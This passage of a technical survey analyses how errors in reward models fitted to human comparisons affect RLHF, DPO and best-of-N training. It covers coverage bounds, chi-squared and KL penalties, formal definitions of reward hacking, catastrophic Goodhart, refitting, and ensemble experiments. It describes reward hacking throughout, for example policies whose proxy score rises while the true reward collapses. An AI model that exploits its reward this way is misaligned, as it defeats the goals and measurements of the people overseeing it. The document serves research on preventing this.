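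The bracket is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ for any $K_{\hat\pi}$, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. The penalty therefore restores the benefit that pessimism lost, which is a bound that depends only on the comparator's coverage. With $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{K_\pi}$, the bound is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{K_\pi}$.

The argument applies whether the error comes from a small reward class, disagreement among annotators or a shortage of data, because all three enter through $\varepsilon$. As data accumulate, $\varepsilon$ falls only to the root-mean-square gap between $r^\dagger$ and $r^*$, so the bound levels off.

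Better optimization cannot remove this limit in general. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that sample from the reference policy and score the responses with a reward model whose mean squared error is fixed at $\varepsilon^2$. It proves that, for any such method and any achievable coverage level $K\ge16$, there are a true reward and a reward model with this error for which the method loses at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt K$ against a comparator whose coverage is no worse than $K$. The guarantee for the chi-squared penalty is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

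Huang, Zhan and colleagues build a chi-squared penalty into DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta(z+\log z)$ and clips extreme reward differences. The term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty and $\log z$ from a Kullback–Leibler penalty. They add the second penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards cannot then be inferred from their probabilities.

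The χPO theorem bounds the method's loss by a term proportional to $\sqrt{K_\pi/n}$ for a suitable $\beta$. It assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for $r^*$ under the combined penalty, which amounts to reward realizability. In the proof outline, this assumption makes the squared error of the implicit reward shrink like $1/n$. Without it, the chi-squared inequality still holds, but the error stops shrinking as $n$ grows.

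Under realizability, $\beta$ should in theory fall like $1/\sqrt n$, in step with the error $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ levels off while $\beta$ keeps falling, the term $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ grows like $\sqrt n$, so the guarantee gets worse with more data. To avoid this, developers would have to base $\beta$ on the approximation error, which they usually cannot measure.

### Why a Kullback–Leibler penalty gives a weaker bound

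The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so very large ratios add little to it. Suppose the reference policy produces some response once in a million times, and $\hat r$ overrates it by 5 but is otherwise exact. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.005. A policy that produces this response 10% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a divergence of about 1.1 nats. $\hat r$ overrates this policy's average reward by 0.5, which is 100 times the root-mean-square error. The chi-squared inequality gives the same factor, since $K_\pi$ is about 10,000 and its square root is about 100.

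A bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence needs more information about the errors. For any $\tau>0$ and any error $e=\hat r-r^*$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\;\le\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{e/\tau}\big].$$

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the best $\tau$ gives a bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or about 0.007 for the numbers above. But even when $\varepsilon$ is small, the exponential average can be very large, or infinite for heavy-tailed errors, so the root-mean-square error alone gives no finite bound.

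The two penalties also produce different policies. Under a chi-squared penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no response becomes more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as before. Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the factor can approach $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

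In a variant of the length example, suppose the reference policy produces lengths 0, 1 and 2 about equally often and length 4 once in 10,000 responses, and annotators compare pairs of its responses. The pseudo-true reward $r^\dagger$ hardly changes. The table compares the average true reward of the policies that are optimal under $r^\dagger$ with each penalty.

| Penalty | $\beta$ | Share of length 4 | Average true reward |
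|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.05 | almost 100% | −4.0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.9 |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 0.4% | 2.0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 18% | 0.9 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0001 | 100% | −4.0 |

A strong Kullback–Leibler penalty also works here, though it slightly lowers the reward because it leaves some probability on length 0. The chi-squared penalty is safe over a wider range of $\beta$, but it also fails when $\beta$ is too small. Its guarantee is loose in this example. The bound on the loss against a comparator that always produces length 2 is smallest at $\beta \approx 0.28$, where it is 1.7, while the actual loss is below 0.01.

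Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a similar case in which the reward class does contain $r^*$. The reference policy produces a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It produces each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the class contains two rewards that disagree about which one is worth 1. In about 14% of samples the data contain neither rare response, so both rewards fit the data equally well.

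If the fit then picks the wrong reward, with $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, DPO produces the worthless response about 96% of the time and χPO less than 1% of the time. DPO also cuts the probability of the safe response from 50% to about 4%, so every response in the data becomes less likely. A larger $\beta$ would reduce this error but keep the policy closer to the reference policy, which often produces worthless responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no $\beta$ lets DPO match χPO's guarantee.

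For language models, the coverage coefficient is often too large for any of these bounds to help. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so $K_\pi\ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. A policy 10 nats from the reference policy has $K_\pi\ge22{,}000$, which allows the error to grow at least 148-fold. The two Gemma models that Ye and colleagues compared were 456 nats apart on average.

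A policy with a large coverage coefficient can still perform well, because the reward model may be accurate on the responses the policy produces. Xu and colleagues trained summarization policies on their pessimistic reward model without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. The policies moved far from the data distribution but generally performed as well as or better than those from other leading methods. A coverage bound could not have guaranteed this performance in advance.

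### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling from the reference policy makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as under that policy. This bounds coverage, with $K_{\hat\pi}\le N$, so the average reward error of the returned response is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$.

A small $N$ limits this error but may miss the good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues bound the loss, up to constants, by

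$$\frac{R\,K_\pi\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$$

once $N$ exceeds a multiple of $K_\pi\log(R/\varepsilon)$. They also prove that in some problems the loss really does grow like $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. In the variant of the length example, best-of-64 returns length 4 only 0.6% of the time and earns about 1.96 on average. With $N=10{,}000$ it returns length 4 in 63% of cases and earns about $-1.8$.

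With the best choice of $N$, best-of-$N$ has a guaranteed loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, compared with order $\varepsilon$ for a chi-squared penalty. For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-$N$ comes close to the $\varepsilon$ rate if the largest density ratio between the comparator and the reference policy is small, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average ratio.

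Huang, Block and colleagues therefore propose sampling from the chi-squared-penalized policy directly. Their method draws $N$ responses to estimate $\lambda(x)$, then draws more and accepts each with probability proportional to the weight in the formula above. Its guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows, because $\beta$ controls coverage separately. It needs on the order of $R/\beta$ draws, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the same procedure with a Kullback–Leibler penalty may need $e^{R/\beta}$.

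They tested the method with the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using up to 8,192 responses per problem. With the smallest reward model (1.4 billion parameters), best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest (7 billion), best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. The comparison favours the new method because they chose its best $\beta$ but held $N$ fixed for best-of-$N$. Many differences across their tasks were not statistically significant, which they suspect is because answers were simply right or wrong. The best policy's average and largest density ratios are then equal, and the theory predicts that best-of-$N$ does nearly as well as the new method.

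### Measuring the error everywhere

Some theorems avoid density ratios by bounding the reward error on every response. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that some linear reward is within $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ of $r^*$ for every prompt and response. Their bound for two-stage training has an estimation term that depends on feature coverage and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, a term for the penalty's effect, and a constant $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$. The constant covers an error of up to $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ at the comparator and another at the chosen policy.

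This constant is valid only if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ measures the error of the reward to which the fit converges. In the length example, the linear reward with slope $-1$ is, after a shift, within 2 of $r^*$ at every length from 0 to 4. Using that error would limit the loss to 4. But the fit converges to $r^\dagger$, which has slope 0.9, and the resulting policy loses 6. The largest error of $r^\dagger$ after the best shift is 4.4, and twice that is 8.8, which is above the actual loss. Developers could not calculate the 4.4 from comparisons of lengths 0 to 2.

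For DPO, Nika and colleagues replace $2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ with the smaller of that constant and a term proportional to $\beta$ times a divergence between the best policy in the class and the best policy overall. If this divergence stays bounded, setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ makes the term vanish as $n$ grows. They conclude that DPO can avoid an error that two-stage training cannot. However, they assume that the policy class contains the best penalized policy for $r^*$, which means DPO's implicit rewards are not misspecified in the relevant sense. Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example violates this assumption. When 83% of comparisons are between A and C, DPO with small $\beta$ almost always produces A, whose reward is 1 lower than B's, however large the sample.

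Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, also bound the error on every response, by a number $\zeta$, but their learner collects data from its own policy. In each of $T$ rounds it receives a prompt, produces a response and observes a noisy reward. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses, which encourages it to try them. The total regret, measured with the Kullback–Leibler penalty included, is at most of order

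$$\frac1\beta\Big[d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of rewards in the class and $d$ measures how hard the class is to explore. Divided by $T$, the misspecification term is $\zeta^2/\beta$ per round, which further rounds do not reduce.

The error is squared in this bound because the penalized objective is flat near its maximum. If a policy is optimal for a reward that is within $\zeta$ of $r^*$ everywhere, its penalized value is below the maximum by $\beta$ times its divergence from the best policy. That divergence is at most $\zeta^2/(2\beta^2)$ by a standard inequality for bounded variables, so the loss is at most $\zeta^2/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.05$ this is 0.001 for $\zeta=0.01$ and 0.1 for $\zeta=0.1$, compared with 0.02 and 0.2 from the bound $2\zeta$. For larger errors or a weaker penalty, $2\zeta$ is the better bound.

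The algorithm needs $\zeta$ as an input. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different values and selecting among them. They leave open how to measure the error only on responses that the policy produces and how to handle heavy-tailed errors. They also leave open how to learn from preferences instead of observed rewards, so their theorem does not yet cover a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

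## When optimizing the pseudo-true reward lowers the true reward

Coverage bounds limit how much a policy can lose under $r^*$ when we optimize $r^\dagger$, but we cannot use them to determine whether it will lose anything. That depends largely on how far we optimize, since a little optimization often raises both rewards.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a pair of rewards can come apart. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$. The rewards $r^\dagger$ and $r^*$ are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

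$$J_{r^\dagger}(\pi')>J_{r^\dagger}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{r^*}(\pi')<J_{r^*}(\pi).$$

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic alone scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If one combination scores higher than another under this reward, it has at least one more clean room out of those two, so its true reward is at least as high even if only the other combination includes a clean kitchen.

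This safety disappears if the robot can randomize. Suppose it switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time and nothing the rest of the time. Its two-room reward rises from 0 to 0.5, but its true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Language models also randomize, because they sample their responses, so for them almost every error in the reward makes it hackable.

To prove this, take a policy that gives every response positive probability, and assume that there are finitely many prompts and responses. Change the probabilities by $t\,v(x,y)$, where $t>0$ is small and $v$ sums to zero over the responses to each prompt. The result is still a policy. If prompt $x$ has frequency $\rho(x)$, the average reward changes by $t\langle v,r\rangle$, where

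$$\langle v,r\rangle=\sum_x\rho(x)\sum_y v(x,y)\,r(x,y).$$

Subtracting a constant from the reward for each prompt does not affect this change, so centre both rewards to average zero over the responses to each prompt. Assume that neither reward is then zero everywhere. Rescale the centred versions of $r^\dagger$ and $r^*$ to $a$ and $b$, with $\langle a,a\rangle=\langle b,b\rangle=1$, and choose $v=a-b$. Then

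$$\langle v,a\rangle=1-\langle a,b\rangle,\qquad \langle v,b\rangle=\langle a,b\rangle-1.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\langle a,b\rangle$ is below 1 unless $a=b$, so this change raises $r^\dagger$ and lowers $r^*$ whenever $a\neq b$. The condition $a=b$ means $r^\dagger$ is a positive multiple of $r^*$ plus a constant that can differ between prompts. The multiple must be the same for all prompts, so $r^\dagger$ can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be hackable.

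Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tasks with many steps. It holds for any set of policies with room to vary every action probability slightly, so considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid it. For finite sets of policies, however, they show that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the vectors recording how often each policy takes each action do not all lie on one line.

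The definition is very demanding. If $\langle a,b\rangle=0.99$, the rewards are hackable, but only 4.5% of small changes in a random direction move them in opposite directions. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the definition may be too strict, since it also counts behaviour that the optimizer is unlikely to find. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little if its reward would undervalue doing so. They also stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked.

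In the length example, the true rewards for lengths 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 2, and the pseudo-true rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1.8. A policy that produces length 0 with probability 0.45 and length 2 otherwise scores 1.0 under $r^\dagger$, compared with 0.9 for always producing length 1. Its true reward is 1.1 instead of 2, so the rewards are hackable. Yet if these are the only lengths available, optimizing $r^\dagger$ with the usual penalty makes length 0 less likely at every $\beta$, which raises the true reward. It is therefore more useful to ask how much optimization it takes to lower the true reward, and how far it falls.

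### The true reward rises and then falls

Write the optimal policy as $\pi_\beta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r^\dagger}$ with $\lambda=1/\beta$. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this kind of reweighting exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify errors in the reward. Differentiating $\log\pi_\beta$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives $r^\dagger$ minus its average under the policy. It follows that

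$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,J_{r^*}(\pi_\beta)=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big(r^\dagger(x,y),\,r^*(x,y)\big)\big].$$

Optimizing the pseudo-true reward more strongly raises the true reward as long as the two are positively correlated among the current policy's responses to a prompt. The policy changes as $\lambda$ grows, so a correlation that starts out positive can become negative.

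Suppose the reference policy produces lengths 0, 1 and 2 with probability 0.33 each and length 4 with probability 0.01. As before, annotators have compared only lengths 0 to 2, so $r^\dagger=0.905\,\ell$. The table gives the exact optimal policies.

| $\beta$ | Divergence from reference (nats) | Share of length 4 | Average $r^\dagger$ | Average $r^*$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1% | 0.93 | 1.28 |
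| 4 | 0.02 | 2% | 1.09 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 4% | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 11% | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 49% | 2.61 | −0.95 |
| 0.05 | 4.61 | almost 100% | 3.62 | −4.00 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from length 0 to lengths 1 and 2, which annotators prefer. As length 4 becomes more common, its low true reward outweighs this gain. The true reward peaks near $\beta=2.1$ and falls below the reference policy's at about $\beta=1.14$, where the divergence is only 0.27 nats. The average of $r^\dagger$ rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the fitted reward would see steady progress.

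In this example, the developers have unlimited comparisons, the annotators make no errors beyond those in the Bradley–Terry model, and the optimization is exact, so estimation error does not cause the decline. Similar curves have appeared in experiments with language models, but estimation error can also contribute to the decline in those experiments.

### A definition based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic reward could be unhackable in the strict sense. They require only that a proxy, a reward used in place of the true one, correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. They call the proxy hackable if a policy optimal for it has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the length example, $r^\dagger$ is a hackable proxy because its correlation with the true reward is 0.54 under the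 reference policy, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from 1.28 to −4.

This definition fits many familiar failures. In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used average speed as a proxy for short commutes, and the two are correlated under a standard model of human driving. When they optimized speed alone, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. The true reward, which is minus the total commute time, fell from about −2,280 to −57,380. In all five of their environments, including one with a language model, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy. They also derived a chi-squared bound like the one discussed under coverage.

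When a reward is fitted to comparisons, its correlation with the true reward has to be measured within each prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common and have two responses each. The true rewards are 10.5 and 9.5 for the first prompt, and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. A fitted reward swaps the two scores within each prompt. If both responses are equally likely, the overall correlation is 0.98, because both rewards are much higher for the first prompt. Yet every change of policy that raises the fitted reward lowers the true reward by the same amount. Comparisons do not determine what constant to add to the fitted rewards for each prompt, so developers could produce a high overall correlation by choosing those constants. The covariance in the derivative above does not depend on them.

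The choice of threshold is also debatable. In the length example, a policy that earned 1.29 would not count as hacking, although weaker optimization would have earned 1.41. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this because they do not regard mediocre results as hacking. Their threshold also gives methods an achievable goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in this sense, by showing that the optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy.

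### Which errors are dangerous

Errors on rare responses barely affect the fit, and a Kullback–Leibler penalty gives little protection against them. If a response's fitted reward exceeds an alternative's by $g$, optimization multiplies its probability relative to that alternative by $e^{g/\beta}$. Making the response rarer therefore lowers the $\beta$ at which it becomes dangerous only in proportion to $1/\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is its probability under the reference policy. In the length example, the policy becomes worse than the reference policy at $\beta\approx1.14$ if length 4 has probability 0.01, at about 0.30 if it has probability one in 10,000, and at about 0.17 if it has probability one in a million. Length 4 would have to be rarer than about one in $10^{17}$ for the example to be safe at $\beta=0.05$.

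Rare responses contribute little to the average error, so a low average is weak evidence that optimizing the fitted reward is safe. For a fixed reference policy, however, a sufficiently small error rules out a large loss. Suppose there is one prompt, the root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, and the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $q$. Then no response's error can exceed $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, and the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has a true reward within $2\varepsilon/\sqrt q$ of the maximum. But for any fixed $\varepsilon$, some reference policies have a $q$ so small that this bound allows a complete failure, and language models give most possible responses extremely small probabilities.

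A feature can also predict quality in the comparisons without causing it. In the earlier correctness example, a reward based on length alone favours longer answers because they are more often correct. If the policy lengthens its answers by adding correct steps, the true reward rises. If it adds the same length of padding instead, the fitted reward rises just as much, but the true reward stays the same, or falls if the padding introduces mistakes. We cannot tell from the comparisons which will happen, because they cover only how length and correctness were related in the responses that annotators saw.

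#### Heavy-tailed errors

The distribution of errors matters as well as their average size. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every $c>0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average fitted reward while their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

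The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which these rewards become more likely. For a heavy-tailed distribution, this logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t\ge1$. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the reward were normal with standard deviation 1, the average could rise by at most 0.55 and 0.07 at these divergences.

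If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence approaches zero, despite its high fitted reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The outcome can be worse in the length example, where $r^\dagger$ is proportional to length and so is heavy-tailed if the reference policy's lengths are. When lengths follow the $t^{-3}$ distribution above, policies of this kind drive the true reward $3\ell-\ell^2$ down without limit.

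The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Bounding the reward prevents the problem, though it may introduce a different error. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to keep losses from growing past the clipping limit.

One study looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts from a chat model, but its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The study also searched for sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This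 is evidence against heavy tails in these models, although the search covered very few of the possible sequences.

Light tails are not enough to make optimization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero if it is unbounded, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. Independence is essential, and it fails in the length example, where the error is largest for the worst response. Having errors average zero at every level of quality is not enough either. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores does not keep finding better responses.

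#### Policies that cannot change freely

Limits on the policy can help or hurt. In the length example, capping length at 2 makes $r^\dagger$ harmless because it removes the only response with a badly wrong score. But a policy with few parameters may have to change the probabilities of many responses together. In the three-response example of Gopalan and colleagues, such a policy could not make A more likely relative to C without making B, the best response, less likely.

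The same problem can arise between prompts. Suppose annotators judge code consistently and poems erratically, so a true reward difference of 1 becomes a fitted difference of 2 for code and 0.5 for poems. The fitted reward correctly ranks every pair of responses to the same prompt, and a policy that can adjust its responses to each prompt separately will improve on both. Now suppose the policy can change only its general style, and one change raises the true reward by 0.5 for code but lowers it by 1 for poems. The fitted reward rises by 1 for code and falls by 0.5 for poems. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the average fitted reward rises by 0.25 while the average true reward falls by 0.25.

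### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

In all these failures, developers fit the reward only once. They can instead ask annotators to compare responses from the current policy, refit the reward and optimize again. This changes $\mu$ and therefore $r^\dagger$. Refitting in this way is probably the best reply to the argument so far, because annotators then judge the responses that the optimizer has made common.

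In the length example, suppose annotators first compare pairs drawn from the reference policy. Only 2% of these pairs contain a response of length 4, yet they lower the fitted slope from 0.905 to 0.67. If a policy then produces length 4 more often, comparisons of its responses lower the slope further. The table shows the true reward where this process can settle, which is where optimizing the reward fitted to a policy's own responses returns the same policy. The penalty is always measured against the original reference policy.

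| $\beta$ | Average $r^*$, reward fitted once | Average $r^*$, refitted until settled |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.95 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | −4.00 | 1.37 |

Refitting slightly lowers the true reward at $\beta=2$, where the smaller slope limits useful optimization. At lower values of $\beta$, refitting prevents the collapse. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope also approaches zero, and the policy settles at a point where it puts about 6% of its probability on length 4 and has a true reward of 1.36.

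The linear class still cannot represent the annotators' preferences. A policy that always produced length 1 or 2 would earn 2, but no single slope ranks both above lengths 0 and 4, so refitting trades off errors in opposite directions. In similar examples from Shi and colleagues, fresh comparisons raised the true reward in one case and left the policy at its flat solution in another. Hong and colleagues' regret bound also keeps its misspecification term in every round.

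The process may also fail to settle. At $\beta=0.5$, suppose the developers use only the newest comparisons and optimize fully in each round. The first slope is 0.67, which makes responses of length 4 common. Annotators dislike those responses, so the next slope is −0.83 and the policy mostly produces responses of length 0. The comparisons then contain almost no long responses, and the slope jumps to 1.63. The true rewards after the three rounds are 0.4, 0.4 and −3.7. Moving the log-probabilities halfway towards the new optimum in each round avoids these swings, and the policy settles at a true reward of 1.41.

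Small steps matter even more for very rare responses. If length 4 has probability one in a million, 10,000 comparisons of the reference policy's responses have only about a 2% chance of including it. At $\beta=0.05$, one round of full optimization can then move the policy from almost never producing length 4 to almost always producing it. Annotators would discover the problem only afterwards, which is acceptable in a test but may not be in a deployed product.

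Refitting works best when the class contains $r^*$ but the old comparisons could not distinguish it from other rewards in the class. For example, comparisons that include responses of length 4 would rule out the earlier cubic reward, which matches the true reward at lengths 0 to 2 but not at length 4. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted reward converges to $r^*$, provided the comparisons cover all the relevant responses.

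Refitting does not help when annotators' choices favor the wrong option. In the 70/30 example, the pooled preference for option 1 stays the same however often the policy produces each option. Similarly, the hospital patients will keep preferring the saltier soups however many they taste. In such cases, developers need different information, such as how strongly each person feels or what happens to the patients' blood pressure.

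## Experiments on reward-model error and uncertainty penalties

In the length example, we can distinguish estimation error from approximation error because we know both $r^*$ and $r^\dagger$. Experiments with language models usually report a single outcome that both errors affect, such as win rate or accuracy, so we can't tell from an improvement alone which error a method reduced.

### Larger reward models and more data

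Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward, to avoid the cost of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

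Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, where the gold score is set to zero. The gold scores closely followed

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}.$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. The best-of-$N$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d=a/b$, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped proxies of every size, and larger ones generally improved faster.

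Adding data to a proxy of fixed size reduces only estimation error. Enlarging the proxy reduces approximation error, because a larger class can come closer to the gold model, but it may also reduce estimation error, because larger pretrained models often learn more from the same comparisons. The measured effect of size therefore combines changes in both errors. The gold model labeled each comparison by always choosing the response it scored higher. Such unanimous preferences have no finite $r^\dagger$, and the researchers had to rescale the proxies afterwards.

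### Why the members of an ensemble make the same mistakes

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores developers combine, for example by taking the average or the lowest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five on tasks that included summarization and helpful dialogue. In some ensembles the members differed in the random seed used for pretraining, and in others only in the seed used for fine-tuning. Members that were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons often disagreed about the responses of an optimized policy. Both kinds reduced reward hacking, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. Neither eliminated it, because sometimes all five members overrated the same responses, such as answers formatted as lists.

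A common pseudo-true reward predicts such shared errors. Write the reward of member $k$ as $\hat r_k=r^\dagger+e_k$. The average of $K$ members then has the error

$$(r^\dagger-r^*)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e_k .$$

If the $e_k$ are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of their contribution to $s/\sqrt5$, and taking the lowest of five subtracts about $1.16\,s$ from the reward on average. Neither rule changes $r^\dagger-r^*$. As data accumulate, $s$ shrinks and the members converge to the same wrong reward. In the length example, the true reward for length 4 is $-4$, but the lowest of five rewards averages about 2.8 if each member has its own 100 comparisons, and about 3.5 if each has 10,000.

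Other explanations fit the same observation. Members trained on the same comparisons share that dataset's sampling error, so they can have estimation error in common. Members that start from the same pretrained model may also generalize in the same way, regardless of the comparisons. The advantage of using different pretraining seeds supports this second explanation. Models pretrained with different seeds still made some of the same mistakes, so a shared pretrained model cannot explain every shared error, but those models had the same architecture and pretraining text.

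Fresh data would help distinguish these explanations. Errors from one sample should change when each member gets its own comparisons. Errors from pretraining should change with the pretrained model. Errors of a common $r^\dagger$ should remain after both changes, as long as the reward class and the comparison distribution stay the same.

Neural networks also allow a more favourable case, in which many rewards fit the comparisons equally well but differ elsewhere. Ensemble members can then converge to different minimizers, and their disagreement persists even with unlimited data. An ensemble can use this disagreement to detect where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined, provided its members differ there. However, five members measure the disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

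### What pessimistic fine-tuning improved

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts. PET lowers the rewards of responses that an optimizer would select. All their policies and reward models had about 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table shows each policy's win rate, with its divergence from the reference policy in brackets where reported.

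| Optimization | Ordinary reward model | PET reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best-of-64 sampling | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 40.2% (9.2) | 36.0% (11.6) |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 7.2% (192.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

PET prevented a collapse even without a penalty. But its best result was only slightly better than that of the ordinary reward model with a penalty, so on this task PET mainly served as a substitute for the penalty. The gain was larger on IMDb, where the policy continues film reviews and a sentiment classifier provides both the preference labels and the true reward. PET reached an average score of 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty.

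Xu and colleagues used only about a quarter of the usual IMDb data to make differences in sample efficiency easier to see. Estimation error was therefore probably large, and PET may have worked mostly by limiting it. They did not repeat the comparison with more data, so we can't tell how much of PET's advantage would remain.

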